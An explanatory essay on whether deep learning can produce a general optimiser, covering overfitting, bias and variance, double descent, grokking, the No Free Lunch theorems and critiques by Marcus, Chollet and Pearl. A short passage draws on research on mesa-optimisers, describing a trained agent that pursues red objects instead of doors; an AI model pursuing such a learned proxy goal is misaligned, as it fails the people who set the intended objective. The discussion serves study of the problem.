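# Can deep learning produce a general optimiser? The overfitting objection and AlphaZero's defeat of Stockfish

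## Neural networks, overfitting and optimisers: what the terms mean

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, mathematical functions with very many adjustable settings, on collections of examples. Image recognition, speech recognition and today's chatbots all use it. For decades, many researchers doubted that deep learning could produce a general optimiser, a system that finds good solutions to many different kinds of problem. They argued that a network only matches patterns in its training examples, and should therefore fail where those patterns no longer hold. In December 2017, the company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, the leading chess engine at the time. AlphaZero had started with only the rules of chess and trained by playing against itself. People disagree about whether the match is evidence against the old objection,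 and the answer depends a good deal on what "overfitting", "optimiser" and "general" mean.

### Training by gradient descent

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of telling photographs of cats from those of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network must turn these into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. It does this with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up along with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve or threshold. The results are the inputs to the next layer. The curve can't be a straight line, because a stack of straight-line layers is equivalent to a single layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and large networks have millions of them or more.

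Nobody sets the parameters by hand. The programmer chooses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples (the average squared difference, for instance). A procedure called gradient descent then changes every parameter a little, over and over, in whichever direction lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, J is the loss, and ∂J/∂θ is the rate at which the loss rises as θ rises. The small number ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Hanada compares the process to searching for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll a little more. The ball may come to rest in a dip that is not the lowest one. In practice, programmers compute the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation and helps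 the parameters escape poor dips.

This recipe isn't specific to cats. It applies to anything with examples and a loss, which is why deep learning appeals to anyone who wants a general system. Its weakness is that the loss covers only the training examples.

### Overfitting, with ten points and a curve

A network could score perfectly in training by memorising every example, so researchers set some examples aside as a test set and measure the trained network on those. Generalisation means doing well on examples not seen in training, and overfitting means doing well on the training examples but badly on new ones from the same source.

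The standard illustration of overfitting uses polynomials and doesn't require a neural network. *Overfitting*, a chapter of an online textbook, draws ten points from the curve sin(1 + x²) for x between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise to each (standard deviation 0.03). It then fits polynomials of rising degree to these points and checks each polynomial against ten fresh points from the same noisy curve. A straight line has two adjustable coefficients, while a ninth-degree polynomial has ten, enough to pass exactly through all ten original points.

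| Degree of polynomial | Mean squared error, ten training points | Mean squared error, ten new points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 0.00147 | 0.00215 |
| 2 | 0.00093 | 0.00137 |
| 3 | 0.00029 | 0.00081 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.00108 |
| 9 | 0.00000 | 0.00231 |

The ninth-degree curve is flexible enough to fit its original points exactly, but it has the largest error on new ones. The straight line does nearly as badly because it is too stiff to follow the bend in the data. The rise in the ninth-degree curve's error from zero to 0.00231 matters more than the small difference between those two scores, which means little with only ten new points. The cubic does best, and hardly any curve could do better, since the noise alone contributes about 0.0009 to the average squared error.

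Overfitting can be seen in a polynomial's coefficients. Bekkers's *Underfitting and Overfitting* reproduces a table from Christopher Bishop's textbook, where the same exercise uses ten noisy points from a sine wave. Ignoring signs, the largest coefficient is about 25 in the cubic and over a million in the ninth-degree polynomial. The ninth-degree polynomial's large positive and negative terms cancel at the ten data points, but the curve swings wildly between them because it has fitted both the signal and the noise. With a hundred points, the same polynomial swings much less, because ten coefficients can't fit the noise in that many points.

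When a polynomial has more coefficients than there are points to fit, infinitely many curves can pass through all the points, and the fitting routine determines which one comes out. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of a polynomial of order 15 fitted to 12 points. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, notes that deep neural networks often have millions of weights, more than the number of observations in their training data, and lists overfitting among their major problems. Bishop cautions alongside his example that the number of parameters is not necessarily the right measure of how flexible a model is, so the polynomials alone don't show that such networks would be useless on new data.

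### New cases of the same kind, and cases of a different kind

People often also use "overfitting" for distribution shift, a separate failure in which the cases met in use differ in kind from those met in training. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) distinguishes the two by fitting curves to noisy points from a tenth-degree polynomial, with x between 0 and 1, and then making predictions for x between 0 and 1.2. With 100 training points, a tenth-degree polynomial overfitted and predicted worse than a straight line, even though the data came from a tenth-degree polynomial. More data fixed the overfitting, and with 10,000 points the tenth-degree fit gave the best predictions between 0 and 1. Its predictions still went wrong quickly past about 1.05, because the extra points all came from the original range and did little to constrain the curve beyond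 it.

An ordinary test set catches the first failure but can miss the second completely. Hanada imagines a collection of photographs in which several of the dogs are Siberian huskies standing in snow. A network may learn the rule that snow means dog. If the test photographs come from the same collection, the rule keeps working, and the mistake appears only when the network is shown something else in snow, such as a cat. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a case involving action. A program is trained in mazes where every door is red and is rewarded for reaching a door. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may still navigate expertly, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

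So a chess program that wins from positions absent from its training games has avoided overfitting in the strict sense. It might still fail if a rule changed or if it were given a problem outside chess, but that would be a different kind of failure. The polynomial experiment shows why the two failures need different remedies, although the distinction between them is not sharp, since someone has to decide which cases count as the same kind.

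### What counts as an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. This is the definition that matters here, and it is narrower than the everyday one, which covers anything that makes something better. Under the narrower definition, behaviour alone is never enough to tell whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very well, but the person who designed it did the optimising, and the cap itself doesn't compare any options.

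A thermostat is a harder case because it has a sensor, a heater to switch, and a stored target temperature, which is something like a goal. But it fails the test because it follows one fixed rule (too cold, heat on) and never compares courses of action. A route planner passes because it works out the travel time of many possible routes and returns the quickest. A chess engine also passes. Plaat describes the design that chess programs have used since Alan Turing proposed it in 1952: a search function plays out possible moves and replies, an evaluation function gives each resulting position a number, and the program picks the move that leads to the best number against the opponent's best play.

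In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects to drawing the line there. He calls systems like the route planner "selection", because they can try out many options before settling on one, and systems like the thermostat "control", because they act in real time and get only one try. The narrow definition excludes a guided missile that steers by formula, using a simple model of the world and no search, even though it hits a very small target. Demski would keep both senses of the word. He points out that a chess engine belongs to both groups, because it has to play each game well move by move and runs a search to choose each move.

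He is right that a system can be effective without search. But the narrow sense is more useful for the dispute over deep learning, because the sceptics' complaint is about what happens inside a network. They think a network only matches patterns and never weighs alternatives, and a definition based on results alone would not address that.

### The process that trains and the network that results

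In deep learning, "optimiser" could refer to either the training algorithm or the trained network. Gradient descent, the training algorithm, is an optimiser by any standard because it searches for parameter settings with a low loss. The trained network may not be one. An image classifier, for example, takes in a picture and outputs a label in one pass through its layers. Gradient descent has optimised it heavily, as a designer optimises a bottle cap, but in general the classifier does not compare options when it runs. After training, the loss plays no part in what the network does.

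A network can still contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a system whose designers built a small look-ahead into the network's own calculations, and other work in which networks learned optimisation procedures through training. They call a network that ends up running its own search a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"). They compare this to evolution, though they admit the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. It produced plants, which carry out fixed routines, and humans, who make plans, sometimes for purposes that do nothing to increase the number of their descendants.

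The distinction matters for AlphaZero, which combined a trained network with a search program written by its engineers. The combination is an optimiser regardless of how the network works internally. Strong play by the whole system cannot show whether the network alone is also an optimiser, so that question needs separate evidence.

### How general is "general"?

A general optimiser works on many kinds of problem without being redesigned for each. Generality is a matter of degree. A route planner can handle any road map but nothing else. A program that can play any board game given its rules is more general, and a person who can play the game, plan the journey and run a business is more general still. It also matters whether the training method or the trained network is general. A training method may be very general even if every network it produces is narrow, and a single network that handles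 many problems without retraining is a stronger achievement.

There is a mathematical limit to how general a method can be. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the first of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a problem consists of labelling ten objects 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the correct labels of eight. There are four ways to label the other two. If all four are equally likely, any guess gets one of the two right on average, however carefully the learner studied the first eight. The same holds for search. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, when searching for a low point, moving uphill beats moving downhill on "as many" problems as it loses, once each win and loss is weighted by its size.

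*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the theorem to argue against the idea of artificial general intelligence. The argument works against a system meant to be best at everything, but hardly anyone proposes one. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reported a similar dispute between LeCun, an AI researcher, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When LeCun attacked the notion of general intelligence, Hassabis replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, but granted that the theorem limits any finite system.

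How much the theorem limits a system in practice depends on which problems the world contains. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems. The set must include every problem that can be made by taking one of its members and shuffling the scores among the candidate solutions. For a route planner, this would mean including maps on which two routes that differ by one side street have unrelated travel times. Real roads are not like that, and Igel and Toussaint argue that practical problems are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

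Wolpert does not accept this as a defence of any particular method. He says the lopsided mix of real problems does not by itself show which method suits it, because a method does well only so far as it fits the mix. The case for neural networks therefore needs evidence that real problems share some structure and that networks are biased towards that structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer some evidence of both. They measure structure by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the data. For almost all conceivable data, no such program is much shorter than the data itself. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits, but the real datasets they tried could be compressed a great deal. They then took networks designed for photographs and trained them on tables of figures,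 such as records of airline delays, laid out as images. The networks still found solutions simple enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error with new entries.

This is a reply to the strongest claim based on the theorem, that every field needs its own specially built learner. But the experiments concern prediction, and a system that predicts well in many fields does not necessarily search for good solutions in any of them.

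## The objection and the researchers who made it

The old doubt about deep learning combines several claims, which different people made at different times. In order, they form an argument with five premises:

1. A trained network is a function fitted to examples.
2. With more parameters than examples, it will memorise them.
3. Where it does generalise, it does so only near its examples.
4. An optimiser keeps meeting situations far from any example.
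5. Programmers have to build planning in, because fitting cannot produce it.

The objection is that training alone cannot yield a general optimiser, and three different claims could support it. One is that networks only memorise, so they fail on anything new. Another is that they generalise, but only to cases close to their training data, while a general optimiser has to handle cases further away. The third is that fitting data can't produce planning, so a network won't weigh alternatives even in familiar situations. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

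Both sides accept the first premise, but it proves little by itself. Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out in 2017 that every behaviour, intelligent or not, amounts to a function from what a system senses to what it does. A grandmaster's choice of moves is one such function. The two sides disagree about how large the function has to be and whether anyone can find it from examples.

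### The bias/variance dilemma

The fear of memorising got a careful mathematical treatment from Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They treated training as a problem in statistics. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh sample D of the same size. Write f(x; D) for the trained network's output on the input x, g(x) for the best possible prediction, and E for the average over all the samples. The expected squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

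E[(f(x; D) − g(x))²] = (E[f(x; D)] − g(x))² + E[(f(x; D) − E[f(x; D)])²]

The first part, the squared bias, measures how far the networks' average answer is from the right one. The second part, the variance, measures how much the networks' answers differ because they were trained on different examples. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias, and a ninth-degree polynomial fitted to ten points has high variance. A network flexible enough to fit almost anything has little bias, but its answers depend heavily on which examples are in its sample.

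Geman and colleagues measured both bias and variance on 1,200 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. To make the task harder, they flipped each pixel with a probability of one in five. They trained networks on 200 images at a time and tested them on 600 others. Even their network with four hidden units (the units between input and output) had over 1,000 weights, more than five times the number of training images. Its error on the test images was lowest after about 100 rounds of gradient descent, then rose while its fit to the training images kept improving. In larger networks, with up to 24 hidden units, the bias fell and the variance broadly rose, as they expected. The variance dipped again in the largest networks, which they attributed to complications in the training. That dip is more interesting now than in 1992, because much larger networks have since turned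 out to generalise well.

Geman and colleagues thought a programmer could reduce overfitting by using fewer units or stopping training early, so they did not hold that a large network must memorise. They worried more about the amount of data. Mathematicians had already proved that a network which grows at the right rate along with its training set will approach the best possible performance on any task. Geman and colleagues accepted this but argued that nobody would ever have enough data for hard problems. They gave the example of a machine that must read every legible handwritten character, in any style and lighting and on any material. The training images could never cover all the possibilities, so the machine would have to extrapolate, probably by treating each new case like the most similar training examples. They concluded that designers must build in the important regularities beforehand.

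A further experiment supported this. They classified each digit by comparing it with the most similar training images, measuring similarity first by how many pixels differed and then by how far one digit had to bend to match the other. The second measure, which treats a shifted 3 as the same as the original, gave significantly fewer errors.

This result also shows how much the third premise depends on what "near" means. Two images can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel but close together under a better measure. If a network could learn a good measure, many new cases would be near its training examples. Researchers at the time hoped that hidden layers would learn one, but Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect them to be much better at this than other statistical methods. Much of the later argument over deep learning is about whether Geman and colleagues were right.

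### Local and extreme generalisation

By 2017, networks with many layers were the standard tool for recognising images and speech, and the leading critics no longer based their objection on memorising. François Chollet, then at Google, had written Keras, a popular software library for building networks. In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), he granted that networks work very well when they have a dense sample of examples. He described a network as a chain of simple, smooth geometric transformations, and compared it to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper one movement at a time. The transformations must be smooth because gradient descent works by measuring slopes.

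Chollet called what such a network can do "local generalization". He thought its outputs quickly stop making sense when the inputs differ even slightly from those in training. People are capable of "extreme generalization", which means adapting to situations they have never experienced, with very little or no new data.

He illustrated the difference with the example of sending a rocket to the moon. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right launch settings, whether from labelled examples or from rewards. People work out the physics and succeed after one or a few attempts. A network steering a human body through a city would have to die many thousands of times before it learned to avoid cars, and it would have to relearn most of what it knew in a new city.

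The rocket example is persuasive partly because launches are expensive. With an accurate simulator, a million trial launches might take only computing time, and the network could practise on almost any case it was likely to meet. But somebody would first have to put the physics into the simulator. Chess is unusual because its rules are a perfect simulator and fit on a page or two. Success at chess would therefore show less about rockets than about what a network can learn when practice takes few resources.

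Chollet also made a stronger claim, that deep learning models could not do anything requiring reasoning or long-term planning, however much data they had. He thought, for example, that no network could be trained to write software from a product manager's description, even with millions of descriptions and programs to learn from. Language models now write software from such descriptions, so the claim was too strong, at least in that case.

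### Marcus and the odd numbers

In January 2018, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, set out ten concerns about deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He argued that many of them arise because networks can interpolate between known examples but can't extrapolate beyond them.

His simplest evidence came from experiments he had run in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied those correctly, along with some even numbers outside the training set, but they failed on all the odd numbers. Given 15, for example, a network would return 14. Adding more hidden units or layers did not help.

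In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1, so 14 is 1110 and 15 is 1111. The training examples were all even, so the correct last digit was always 0 and gradient descent never trained the network to output a 1 there. The rules "copy the number" and "copy the number but end it in 0" fit the examples equally well. People prefer the first because they expect one rule to cover every digit. Marcus's networks had separate weights for each digit, so nothing in their design favoured the first rule.

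This makes the experiment good evidence about one kind of wiring and weaker evidence about neural networks in general. A designer could make all the digits share the same weights, so that the network treats the last digit like the others. Marcus acknowledged that image networks already do something similar through convolution, which applies the same weights at every position so that a shape learned in one corner of a picture is recognisable in another. But he argued that this solves only one class of problem and that deep learning had no general solution. He also cited newer failures. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen networks that answered questions about short passages of text. When they inserted an irrelevant sentence into the passages, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

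None of this depends on overfitting in the strict sense. Marcus described the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. It had 60 million parameters and roughly a million training images, and he said the approach worked well on that task. If networks with more parameters than examples could not generalise, that one should have failed on new pictures. Marcus also wrote, in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* in Nautilus, that deep learning was "a terrific tool" for recognising things like syllables and objects.

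The fourth premise, that the world keeps producing cases unlike the training examples, worried him. He asked how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and said that no training set would contain the answer. An optimiser has an extra difficulty because it looks for unusually good options, which are often unlike the ordinary cases that fill a training set.

### Curve fitting, and what happens when you act

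Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, made a different objection. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranged questions in three levels. The lowest is association, which covers what seeing one thing tells us about another. The next is intervention, which covers what will happen if we do something. The highest is counterfactuals, which cover what would have happened if we had acted differently. He argued that information from one level cannot answer questions from a higher one, and put deep learning on the lowest level, along with textbook curve fitting.

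In one of his examples, a shop owner wonders what would happen if the shop doubled its price. Suppose that half the weeks are busy and half are quiet, and that the chance of selling out is as follows.

| | Quiet week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | 40% | 90% |
| Double price | 10% | 60% |

Doubling the price cuts the chance by 30 percentage points in either kind of week. But suppose the shop has been doubling its price in 80% of busy weeks and only 20% of quiet ones. Its records will then show that it sold out half the time at each price. A curve fitted to price and sales would find no effect at all. To predict what happens when the shop sets the price regardless of the week, Pearl averages over the kinds of week according to how common they are:

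P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

Here X is the price, Y is selling out, z is the kind of week, and "do" marks a deliberate choice rather than an observation. The chance of selling out is 65% at the usual price and 35% at double. The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on knowing that the kind of week influences both the price and the sales. Pearl argues that no number of sales records can establish this on their own.

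Pearl also addressed overfitting. Some defenders of deep learning had told him that curve fitting tries to maximise the fit, whereas deep learning tries to avoid overfitting. He answered that a system's objective makes no difference if it refers only to properties of the observed data. His objection would therefore stand even if overfitting were eliminated.

Pearl's argument concerns passive observation, which limits how far it applies to games. He wrote that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that planning programs learn them by carrying out actions. A program that chooses its own chess moves and records what follows is also learning from its actions. It also has the rules, which specify exactly what each move does to the board. His objection therefore applies more to a network trained on records of other people's decisions than to one that learns by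 playing. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl repeated that deep learning was curve fitting but said he was "very impressed", because he had not expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

### Where the planning comes from

Darwiche had made a related distinction between two ways of building AI. In the model-based approach, programmers represent knowledge about the world and the program reasons with it. In the function-based approach, they fit a function that goes straight from input to answer. His example was a device in which air blown into a balloon lifts a lever. With enough measurements, programmers can fit a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air. But the function can't predict the height if somebody pinches the balloon, whereas a person who understands the mechanism can work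 out what will happen. The programmers could add inputs for pinching and then for other kinds of interference, but the function would keep growing.

Darwiche applied this distinction to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. He described AlphaGo as a program that combined two neural networks with tree search and other techniques that AI researchers had developed over decades, and he denied that the whole program was a neural network. He left open whether a network of practical size could play competitive Go by itself. His version of the fifth premise could thus be tested by taking the search program away.

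Chollet was less cautious. In a second essay, *The future of deep learning*, he wrote that expert programmers had designed and hard-coded most of the "intelligence" in AlphaGo, and that learning happened only in specialised parts. He said his points applied equally to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and to learning from labelled examples. But he expected that people would eventually not have to write the planning part, because future systems would assemble their own programs from loops, conditions and search routines, with little human involvement, using training methods that go beyond gradient descent.

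Marcus proposed a hybrid of networks, which are good at perception, and symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables. The equation f = ma gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried, and he thought networks lacked anything comparable. One of the tests of progress he suggested was general game playing, in which learning one game has to help with the next. He wrote that a system that learned many games separately would not pass, so he was asking for a general network rather than a general training method.

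Chollet and Marcus were therefore making a narrower claim than the fifth premise suggests. They doubted that gradient descent on an ordinary network would produce planning, and both expected a combination of learning and programmed reasoning to do better. A victory by such a combination would fit their views, but evidence that gradient descent had produced look-ahead inside a network would be much harder to reconcile with them.

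### Why chess looked like a hard test

A network that treats similar inputs alike should have trouble with chess, where moving one piece by one square can change the result. Suppose White has a king on h1 and a pawn on a5, Black has only a king, and it is Black's move. If the black king is on e5, it can catch the pawn and draw. If it is one square further away, on f5, it arrives a move too late, so the pawn becomes a queen and White wins. The two positions are almost identical as lists of pieces and squares, and someone has to count the moves ahead to see that their results differ.

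The smoothness that Chollet emphasised does not prevent a network from making such distinctions, because a smooth function can be very steep. It does suggest that learning them would take very many examples close to every point where the value changes, and chess has far too many positions to cover them all.

Experience with other games suggested the same conclusion. In the 1990s a neural network called TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing several hundred thousand games against itself, and could compete with the best human players. In *TDLeaf(λ)*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver discussed why this was much harder in chess. The value of a backgammon position changes fairly smoothly with the number of pieces on each point, the dice add some variety to the games, and looking one move ahead was enough against human opponents. In chess, a program usually has to search deeply before it can judge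 a position with tactical threats. Each extra move of depth multiplies the number of positions to evaluate, so each evaluation has to be quick. Most chess programs therefore used simple weighted sums, which are much faster to compute than a neural network.

Baxter and colleagues also tried self-play. Their chess program, KnightCap, combined search with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights after each game. Starting with standard values for the pieces, it played 308 games on an internet chess server, and its rating rose from 1650 to about 2110, the level of a US master. They then trained another copy from the same starting point through 600 games against itself. The copy trained on the server beat the self-taught one by 89 points to 11 in a 100-game match. Because chess has no dice, a program playing itself tends to repeat much the same game, and KnightCap's games against itself looked very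 different from those between people of similar strength.

This was weak evidence against self-play in general, because six hundred games is far fewer than TD-Gammon trained on, and a weighted sum can't represent much of what makes a chess position good. But the result helps explain why few people would have expected a network that learned chess from the rules alone to play well.

Chess was an easy test in another respect. Marcus expected deep learning to work best in highly stable worlds, such as Go, whose rules never vary. The rules of chess don't vary either, so a program could master the game without adapting to a change of rules.

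## Networks that can memorise noise and still generalise

The objection's second premise, that a network with more parameters than examples will memorise them, is the easiest to test. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested it in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by giving networks labels they could only memorise.

### The random-label experiment

They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network once on the true labels and once with every training label replaced by a random one. A picture of a dog might then carry the label "airplane", and nothing in a picture could help to predict its label. They kept the network's design, the images and the training settings the same.

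| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

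Each network had more than 20 parameters per training image and could memorise almost any labels in only modestly more time than it took to train on the true ones. Yet when the same networks were trained on the true labels, their accuracy on new pictures was far above the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

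A network can also memorise and learn at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels. Their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels and reached the level of guessing only as that share approached 100%.

The usual explanations of generalisation relied on capacity, roughly the range of labellings that a network can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the classical result that if capacity is small enough for the number of examples, training error is probably close to test error for every function the network could compute. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is almost the same as the experiment, because it measures how closely a network can match random labels of +1 and −1. A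 network that matches them perfectly gets the maximum score, and the classical result then puts no limit on its test error.

Other measures of capacity also can't explain why Inception generalised so much better in one run than in the other. Capacity depends on the network and perhaps on the images, but not on which labels are correct, so it was identical in both runs. Yet the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. This counts against sceptics who thought that high capacity must ruin generalisation, and equally against anyone who thought that networks generalise because their design keeps their capacity lower than it appears.

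The networks also did not depend on regularisation, techniques that discourage overfitting. The results above come from training without it. When Zhang and colleagues added random cropping of the images and weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, Inception's test accuracy rose only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

### Double descent

If large networks can generalise, the textbook picture of overfitting must be incomplete. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended it by enlarging their models beyond the size at which they first fit the training data exactly. The test error fell, rose to a peak near that size, and then fell again, often below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent. The standard illustration of overfitting, a ninth-degree polynomial through ten points, is at the peak,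 so it doesn't show the second fall in error.

A small example explains the peak. Suppose the right answer is always the sum of two inputs, and a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Its weights should be 1 and 1. With one training example, inputs (1, 1) and answer 2, any two weights that add up to 2 will fit, including (2, 0) and (100, −98). Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. (It's also the right answer here, which is luck.)

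Now add a second example with inputs (1, 1.1). The correct output is 2.1, but a measurement error makes it 2.3. Only the weights (−1, 3) fit both examples. An error of 0.2 has moved each weight by 2, and for inputs (1, 0) the model outputs −1 instead of 1. With more weights than examples, many sets of weights would again fit, including some with small values, and the noise would cause smaller errors.

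Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact average error for a larger case of this kind. In one of their settings, the answer depends on 100 inputs plus some noise, and there are 40 training examples. The model uses p of the inputs, chosen at random, and takes the smallest weights that give the best fit. When p is 38 or less, the expected squared error is

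(1 − p/100 + 0.04) · (1 + p/(39 − p))

and when p is 42 or more, it is

1 − 0.4 · (2 − 59/(p − 41)) + 0.04 · (1 + 40/(p − 41))

| Inputs used (p) | Expected squared error on new cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.74 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.44 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

A model that uses no inputs and always answers zero beats every model with 1 to 38 inputs. The best model uses all 100, although it has two and a half times as many weights as examples. But larger models aren't always better. If somebody knows which inputs matter most and adds those first, the best model has no more inputs than examples.

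Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern image and translation networks, and also over the course of training, when a large network's test error could fall, rise and fall again. Near the peak, extra data could increase test error, because a network that had comfortably fitted a small training set could only just fit a bigger one. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives a formula for a linear model with 1,000 weights. In his example, the error above the unavoidable noise is about 0.19 with 900 training examples and about 1.0 with 990.

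The peak is easy to miss in practice. It was strongest when some training labels were wrong, and it usually disappeared if Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training at the best moment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a 2025 paper, notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. But the case against the second premise depends only on the good performance of models far beyond the peak.

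Double descent also leaves the bias/variance formula of 1992 intact, though it contradicts the assumption that variance keeps rising with model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak mainly to variance, which can become very large when a model only just fits its data and shrink again as the model grows. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. Individual image networks trained with 20% random labels had the usual peak in test loss, but averaging the predictions from eight training runs removed it. Averaging cancels differences between runs, so the peak should disappear if those differences caused it.

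### Grokking

A network can also memorise first and generalise much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions. It received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 49 comes after 48.

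The network, which had about 400,000 parameters, answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, so anyone who stopped training at step 10,000 would have seen only memorisation. It took close to a million steps to answer nearly all the unseen questions correctly.

Power and colleagues called this grokking. It doesn't always happen. On a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training time they allowed, even with 95% of the table as training data. On another task, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes they tried.

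Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed the delay to the overall size of the weights. Large weights can give a low training loss, but the test loss is low only when the weights are in a middle range, so a network may fit its examples long before its weights reach that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images and text and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression, so an explanation of it can't depend on anything unique to neural networks.

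### Why do large networks generalise?

The most popular explanation is that training favours simple functions among the many that fit the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with a polynomial of order 15 and a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial can fit complicated data, but the penalty keeps the higher-order terms small unless the data require them. In his tests it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of order 15, whether the data were few or many, simple or complicated.

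Wilson also argues that decades-old theorems cover such cases, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". One of them puts a limit on test error that depends on how far the trained network can be compressed:

test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here C is the size of the compressed network in bits, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits. With δ at 1%, its test error is at most 26%. Now suppose a network has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes. Those labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a compressed network that reproduces them can hardly be smaller. The formula then gives a limit of 107%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

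Compressed size, unlike capacity, can therefore distinguish the two runs of the random-label experiment. Wilson reports that researchers have obtained meaningful limits of this type even for language models with billions of parameters.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied by explanations of generalisation that appeal to simplicity. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, whereas the new explanations call a single trained function simple because it has small weights or a short description. They argue that no theorem links that sort of simplicity to generalisation. Wilson's formula is not a counterexample, because it comes from a more general theorem that allows any ranking of functions fixed before seeing the data, including one that favours long descriptions. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee when the ranking happens to put the trained function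 near the top. It doesn't explain why short descriptions so often suit real data, which depends on what the world is like.

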